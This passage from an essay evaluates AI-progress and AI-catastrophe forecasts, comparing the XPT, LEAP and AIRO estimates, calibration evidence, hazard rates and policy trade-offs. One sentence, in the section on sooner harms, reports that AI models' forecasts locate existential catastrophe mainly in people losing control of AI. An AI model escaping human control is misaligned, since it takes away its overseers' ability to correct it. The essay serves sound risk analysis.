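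If the 2026 question had the same rule, the answer will be no. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that nobody had received a prize for the new proofs as of December 3, and nobody could have met the two-year condition. A forecast of 5% would then have been slightly too high. Alexander presents it as an underestimate, so he presumably means a question that only asked for a solution, in which case an event forecast at 5% happened.

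The same difficulty affects the longer forecasts. LEAP's median probability for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the experts' median for 2040 as 60%. These probabilities look far too low now that AI has solved two of the problems. But the 2030 question could still resolve as no, because the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would last until 2033.

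Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has different requirements. An AI "operating independently" must solve one of the problems, and the proof must be published in a peer-reviewed journal. When the question had 17 forecasters, their median date was December 2035. The Riemann proof might not qualify, because Alpöge guided the work. The Navier-Stokes result is more likely to qualify, because the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents did not contribute as experts on the subject.

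Todd gave a 7% chance of a major AI solution by December 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off", although no proof from 2026 could meet the Clay Institute's two-year condition by then. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. That looks about 20 years too late even if official recognition takes until 2033.

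### How much one surprise shows

If a calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will happen.

Suppose we are unsure whether a group is calibrated or slow, where "slow" means that the events it rates at 5% really happen 25% of the time. Each event that happens is five times as probable if the group is slow. Each event that doesn't happen is about 1.3 times as probable if the group is calibrated. Over 20 independent forecasts of 5%, the evidence adds up like this:

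| Events that happened | What the record favours |
|---|---|
| 1 | Calibrated, by 18 to 1 |
| 2 | Calibrated, by 3 to 1 |
| 3 | Slow, by 2 to 1 |
| 5 | Slow, by 90 to 1 |

One solved Millennium Problem among 20 such forecasts would therefore be a good sign for the forecasters. We can't do this calculation for the real forecasters because neither Alexander nor Todd lists all the unlikely AI events they considered, including those that didn't happen.

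Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, because an unbiased group should be surprised in both directions. How much stronger depends on whether the surprises had separate causes. If the XPT's four AI results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in the table, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and the Olympiad tests some of the same skills as MATH. If all four surprises had a single cause, they would provide about as much evidence as one typical question, which favours the experts by only 3 to 1.

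### Why the forecasts were too slow

One explanation is that superforecasters rely on base rates, which mislead when the pace of change shifts. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Problems in the 25 years after the prizes began, an average rate of 4% a year. Someone who started from that record could easily arrive at 5% for 2026.

Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that people who practise on short-term questions may learn habits that fail on longer ones. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think is a good habit over a few months but may be a bad one over ten years. It worked well on many XPT questions, where predicting no change did as well as the average participant, but on AI it failed within two or three years.

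Todd admits to a related mistake, which is expecting steady gains from a score that is growing exponentially. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first step and expects another two points each time will forecast 10% for the date when it reaches 32%. Todd also says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, which suggests that some of his error was bad luck.

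Bad luck could explain a lot more if all the questions depended on the same acceleration. A forecaster who gave it a 30% chance would have been too slow on FrontierMath, programming tests and task length all at once, and would have done nothing wrong. The difficulty with this explanation is that superforecasters made the same mistake in earlier periods. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast scores on MATH and MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and that in the second year machine learning researchers had improved their calibration while superforecasters still expected too little. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says instead that experts underestimated progress even more than the other forecasters did, so the order of the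 groups is less certain than the direction of the error.)

People may also be more likely to remember and write about questions whose outcomes surprised them, which could skew Todd's and Alexander's lists. The XPT's results largely avoid this problem because the organisers chose the questions in 2022, before the outcomes were known.

Benchmark forecasts may also be unrepresentative of AI forecasts in general. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that an older set of forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a survey of AI researchers from six years before ChatGPT with what had happened since, and judged their forecasts of 32 milestones "just right".

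Selection and bad luck probably explain part of the pattern, especially in the informal lists, but not all of it, because superforecasters also underestimated benchmark scores in contests that began in 2021, 2022 and 2025, with questions written in advance. Moving a forecast of when AI will pass some test to an earlier date is therefore justified. How far to move it is uncertain, because AI 2027, which predicted rapid change, overestimated the pace of progress.

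### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who underestimate AI's abilities may also underestimate its dangers. If a catastrophe requires AI that is much more capable than today's, then

P(catastrophe by a date) = P(capable AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date if so)

Suppose a forecaster gives capable AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 when she should have said 10%. If her probability of catastrophe given capable AI stays the same, her estimate of catastrophe by 2030 should be ten times as high. The correction matters much less for 2100. If she gives capable AI an 80% chance by then and should have said 95%, her estimate of catastrophe rises by less than a fifth. The XPT will eventually provide a partial check on forecasts of when capable AI will arrive. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence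 exists, while experts gave 9%.

The second number might need to rise too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that surprises make every category of AI risk worse, because companies and governments plan for gradual change and have less time to prepare when it comes suddenly. The same bias may also affect both numbers, since a forecaster who gave too much weight to how rarely anyone solves a Millennium Problem may do the same with the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity.

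However, the second number depends on what people do with capable AI and how they respond to its dangers, and forecasters can be wrong about these even when they are right about capabilities. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into systems that reason in writing and then into agents. But most of the essay's political and cultural forecasts failed, as Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo was too pessimistic about some of AI's harms. He expected a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred, and he now thinks he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views.

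Large gains in AI's abilities have also had smaller effects than one might guess. Todd correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even though he underestimated the test scores. Mayland argues that regulation and physical limits delay AI's use, and compares its abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. More capable AI could also help people build defences, which would lower the second number.

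The record so far is a good reason to raise estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few years, if those estimates were low because capable AI seemed unlikely to arrive so soon. It is a much weaker reason to raise estimates for the whole century. People who already expected capable AI by 2050 and still thought the danger was small mostly believed that such AI was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and no benchmark has tested that belief.

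### 2027 or 2050

Forecasters now disagree by decades about when AI will overtake human professionals. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

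In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development by a substantial amount.

The definitions differ, but that can't account for much of the gap. Beating top experts is harder than beating 90th-percentile professionals, although "virtually all tasks" allows a few exceptions that "every occupation" does not. Timing may explain more, because the panel answered before AI solved its first Millennium Problem. The AI Futures Project had seen that result, as well as an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company.

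Each group's record gives some reason to doubt its dates. LEAP's forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, and *AI 2027* overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for help from AI itself, they expected it to take longer, because the growth of computing power and research staff would slow. Their November forecast is more aggressive. Correcting for the LEAP panel's underestimates would bring its dates forward, but nobody knows whether a forecaster whose FrontierMath prediction was three years late is likely to be three or twenty years late on this question.

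The start of 2028 will provide some evidence, though perhaps not much. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by then and a typical panel member gives it 3%. If it arrives, the result will favour the AI Futures Project by about 17 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the panel by only about 2 to 1, and the project could reasonably say that it had given the milestone only a 50% chance. A deliberate slowdown would make the result harder to score, because the project's forecasts for 2027 assume there won't be one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away. If both groups entered, they would build up a shared record well before 2047.

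## What long-range estimates of AI catastrophe can tell us

Governments can't wait until the 2040s to decide how seriously to take AI risk, so for now they have to work with existing forecasts. The main ones come from three projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. The XPT collected its forecasts in 2022. The LEAP panel answered similar questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The newest project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), launched in September 2026 and uses only AI models as forecasters.

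The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts each week from four of the most capable models available. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The Institute publishes the median of the four forecasts.

| Forecasters | Date | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
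| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | Same | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe, and over 10% of those alive when a five-year period begins are dead when it ends | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO's AI models | September 10, 2026 | A catastrophe kills at least 10% of the world's population, and AI is the proximate cause | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
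| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction or cuts the population below 5,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | Same | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

AIRO's models also gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months.

The highest median estimate for catastrophe by 2100 is about six times the lowest. For 2030 the ratio is 47, although the XPT's participants were forecasting eight years ahead and AIRO's models only four. The LEAP experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are less than half those of the XPT's experts. This doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the two projects recruited different people, and many of the XPT's experts had links to effective altruism.

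The meaning of "catastrophe" can vary between studies by more than any difference in the table. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carry on as usual. These estimates are far higher than LEAP's 0.3%, but they also cover much smaller events. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and $100 billion is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year.

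### How much risk each year carries

A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. To get an average yearly rate from two cumulative forecasts:

yearly risk = 1 − ((1 − later forecast) / (1 − earlier forecast))^(1 / years between them)

AIRO's forecasts imply a 99.53% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without an AI catastrophe and a 94% chance of reaching the end of 2050. Dividing the second by the first gives a 94.4% chance of getting through the 20 years in between, which is equivalent to a risk of 0.29% a year.

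| Period | AIRO's forecast for the end of the period | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to December 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

A forecast of 0.01% for the next year is consistent with 12.3% for the century, because the risk accumulates over many years and can be higher in later ones. For the same reasons, a healthy 30-year-old has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year but is almost certain to die within 80 years. For AI, the increase in yearly risk matters more than the number of years, since a constant risk of 0.01% a year would add up to only 0.74% by the end of 2100.

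In AIRO's models, the risk must therefore grow quickly. The average yearly risk is 14 times as high between September 2027 and the end of 2030 as it is in the first 12 months. If the risk grew at a constant rate, it would nearly triple each year and reach about 0.5% a year by the end of 2030. That is already above the average for the next two decades, so the risk would have to stop growing around then and fall somewhat. The published figures are also compatible with a sudden jump in risk when AI reaches some level of ability.

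The lower rate after 2050 could reflect uncertainty about whether advanced AI is dangerous, even if AI never becomes safer. Suppose there is a 15% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a 2.3% risk of catastrophe every year from 2031, and an 85% chance that it poses no risk. Together with the risk before 2031, these assumptions give about 6% by 2050 and 12.5% by 2100, almost exactly AIRO's figures. The overall yearly risk falls because each decade without a catastrophe makes it less likely that AI is dangerous.

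The human forecasters' medians also imply that the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050, at 0.04% for the XPT's superforecasters, 0.24% for its AI experts and 0.09% for LEAP's experts. LEAP's rate hardly changes, though, since it is about 0.07% a year before 2031 and 0.06% after 2050. LEAP's experts and AIRO's models therefore disagree about how the risk changes over time as well as how large it is.

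### Whether AI models forecast as well as people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the main case for taking AI forecasts seriously. ForecastBench is the Institute's test for comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

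Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters in its own tournaments. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best AI systems by about 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus summer contest in August.

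Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. The Institute had already listed the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

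Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy market prices, which ForecastBench shows to everyone who takes the test. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price on display. None was demonstrably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. On ForecastBench's scale, where someone who always says 50% scores 50, the market-question scores were:

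| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The Institute's baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, with the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The best AI systems and the superforecasters are about equally good at slightly improving on a market price. This is a real skill, but an AI catastrophe in 2050 has no good market price to improve on. Without a price, the baseline models did little better than guessing. But they lacked the tools of the best entries, so AIRO's models, which can search the web, would probably do better.

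Neither contest has questions like AIRO's long-range ones. ForecastBench's early rankings use data questions that resolve within about ten days, and its main leaderboard adds a system after 50 days. Metaculus's tournament questions are also short-term. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions from July 2024 had resolved, so the longest comparisons with people run for about two years.

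Very small probabilities are just as hard to test. Of the 3,175 resolved ForecastBench market questions for which Dominus had full price data, about half, or roughly 1,600, had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Even if all 1,600 were about events with a 0.01% chance of happening, there would be only a 15% chance that any of those events happened.

AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, which makes large tests in simulated worlds much easier to run. But their forecasts about the real world in 2050 still can't be checked until then.

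### Whether AI forecasts are independent

Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who thought about the question separately. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

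Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. The explanations in 18% of their answers mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. AIRO's models can also look up published estimates, and their figures of 6% for 2050 and 12.3% for 2100 are very close to the XPT experts' 5% and 12%. This could be a coincidence, but if the models started from the XPT figures, AIRO adds little independent evidence.

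Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7% for a very cheap model to 13.2% for a costly one. More capable models may understand the danger better, but they may also have absorbed more writing by people who worry about AI, and newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones. Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like the best human forecasters, underestimated AI progress, which makes it harder to believe that the higher estimates reflect superior insight.

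The Forecasting Research Institute makes fairly modest claims about AIRO. It says the ForecastBench results give "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be state of the art, but acknowledges that AIRO's forecasts are different from ForecastBench's. It calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people, and its forecasts about particular policies preliminary. The median doesn't show how much the models differ, but the institute also publishes each model's answers, which range from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050.

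### When the exact number matters

A 0.1% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 means 8 million expected deaths, while a 0.0001% chance means 8,000. Whether this thousandfold difference changes a decision depends on what the options cost.

Suppose a government could reduce the risk by a tenth in either of two ways. It could spend $100 million on a system for reporting AI accidents, or halt AI development for a year, delaying new medicines that would have saved 100,000 people.

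| Option | If the risk is 0.0001% | If the risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting system | Prevents 800 expected deaths, at $125,000 each | Prevents 800,000 expected deaths, at $125 each |
| One-year halt | Prevents 800 expected deaths, costs 100,000 lives | Prevents 800,000 expected deaths, costs 100,000 lives |

The reporting system is worth its cost at both the highest and lowest risk estimates. Even at the lowest, it would cost $125,000 per expected death prevented, far less than the $2.2 million per death implied by one of AIRO's severity thresholds, which equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion in damage. The government can therefore adopt the system without settling the thousandfold disagreement about the risk. Whether to impose the halt, however, depends on which estimate is right. A halt would save far more lives than it would lose if the risk is 0.1%, but would be a terrible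 mistake if the risk is 0.0001%. The lives saved and lost would be equal at a risk of 0.0125%.

Even the reporting system wouldn't be worth its cost at every probability. At 1 in 30 million, the public's median estimate when the Institute showed people examples of rare events, it would cost about $3.75 million per expected death prevented. The assumption that it reduces the risk by a tenth matters just as much. If it reduced the risk by only a thousandth, it would cost $12.5 million per expected death prevented at a probability of 1 in a million. Forecasters have spent far more effort estimating the risk than estimating how much a given policy would reduce it.

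Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts in the XPT disagreed about the risk from AI, but both said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing existential catastrophes and the largest share of 100 new researchers' time. The two groups differed only when they were asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. In that case, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

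### Giving a range

A forecaster could avoid false precision by putting the risk between 0.0001% and 0.1%. With that range, the government could buy the reporting system without further research but couldn't yet decide about the halt.

Deciding on the halt requires knowing how likely each end of the range is. If the only possibilities are 0.0001% and 0.1%, the halt saves more lives than it loses as long as the higher figure has at least a 12% chance of being right. A 12% chance is a more familiar kind of probability than 0.0125% and may be easier to discuss, but it is no easier to check.

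The 12% is the arithmetic mean of the two risks, weighted by how likely each is. Some analysts use the geometric mean instead. A comment on *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about uncertainty in these estimates, shows why this is a mistake when one person is unsure which of two risks is the true one. If you flip a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one with a 99% chance of heads and the other with a 1% chance, your overall chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean gives 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which add up to about 20% instead of 100%.

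Ranges often cover only experts' best guesses and leave out each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. Even a range that includes both can miss the truth, since all the experts could share a mistake.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

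LEAP also asked its experts to suppose that AI progress by 2030 is either slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Separate estimates for each scenario are more useful than a single number because readers can apply their own views about AI progress. If these were the only two scenarios, the experts' overall figure of 2% by 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. Someone who accepted the experts' estimate for each scenario but gave rapid progress an 80% chance would get an overall figure of 4.2%.

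Conditional forecasts also help to locate a disagreement. After the XPT, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction rose from 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without that assumption to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank from about ninefold to sixfold. Their disagreement about when AI will become powerful therefore seems to explain only a small part of their disagreement about risk. (The follow-up question asked about extinction without specifying the cause, so the comparison is rough.)

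The LEAP figures don't show that slowing AI down would make a catastrophe one fifth as likely. In Alexander's example, if the Democrats win in 2026 because the economy is already bad, it may still be bad in 2027, and a forecaster could correctly link the two without believing that the Democrats caused the problem. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more likely in a world where companies are already racing and cutting corners on safety. A policy that slowed progress without changing the companies' behaviour might then reduce the risk by less than the difference in the table. LEAP's forecasters did explain part of that difference causally, saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

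A similar AIRO question uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are. In September, the median forecast from AIRO's models for the top score on March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model's forecast was conditioned on a high score, with only a 25% chance of being exceeded by that model's own estimate, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. This result calls for particular caution because Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the best models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

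### Harms that may come sooner

LEAP also asked about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups thought that if it does happen, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

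These are ordinary probabilities with fairly close dates, so they can help show which forecasters to trust. The 272 experts in the study gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. LEAP's 15% is for a similar financial loss and far fewer deaths. The risks aren't independent, and some, such as rising inequality, do damage too gradually to count as an event. But the gap is so wide that by 2031 we should have some idea which group was closer.

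Learning about the chance of a global catastrophe would be much harder. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. In the AI models' forecasts in Kauk's study, an existential catastrophe came overwhelmingly from people losing control of AI. We might learn very little about that danger from a power cut that kills 50 people. The power cut might even reduce the danger, since some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity.

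Larger harms are probably more like a global catastrophe, but they are also rarer. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Researchers can quickly check whether a model has passed such a test, but checking the 1.5% estimate takes far longer. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the yearly risk is 1.5% and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

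### What could change within a year

Some of LEAP's questions will have answers in 2027. People reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, LEAP's experts expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The actual figure will be some evidence of how well they understand AI's effect on crime, although fraud can rise for many other reasons.

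Even a clear-cut event can fail to settle a forecasting question. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

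A good early indicator should change people's estimates of catastrophe, but a single indicator will rarely change them much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A reader who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right would estimate about 10%. An event that is twice as likely if the worried group is right should raise that estimate to about 13%, and equally strong evidence in the other direction should lower it to about 7%. Several independent indicators could change the estimate much more, but somebody has to judge how strongly each one bears on catastrophe, and those judgments have no track record either.

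AIRO's short-range and long-range forecasts can also be checked against each other. Its models now give a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months, but their 2030 forecast implies an average of 0.14% a year from September 2027. Unless reassuring evidence emerges, their 12-month forecast should therefore rise substantially over the next few years. If it is still 0.01% in September 2029 and they still give a 0.47% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, the two forecasts will contradict each other, because the 0.47% will then cover only about 15 months. That would be a good reason, long before 2050, to distrust the models' forecasts, though consistency alone wouldn't show that they are accurate.
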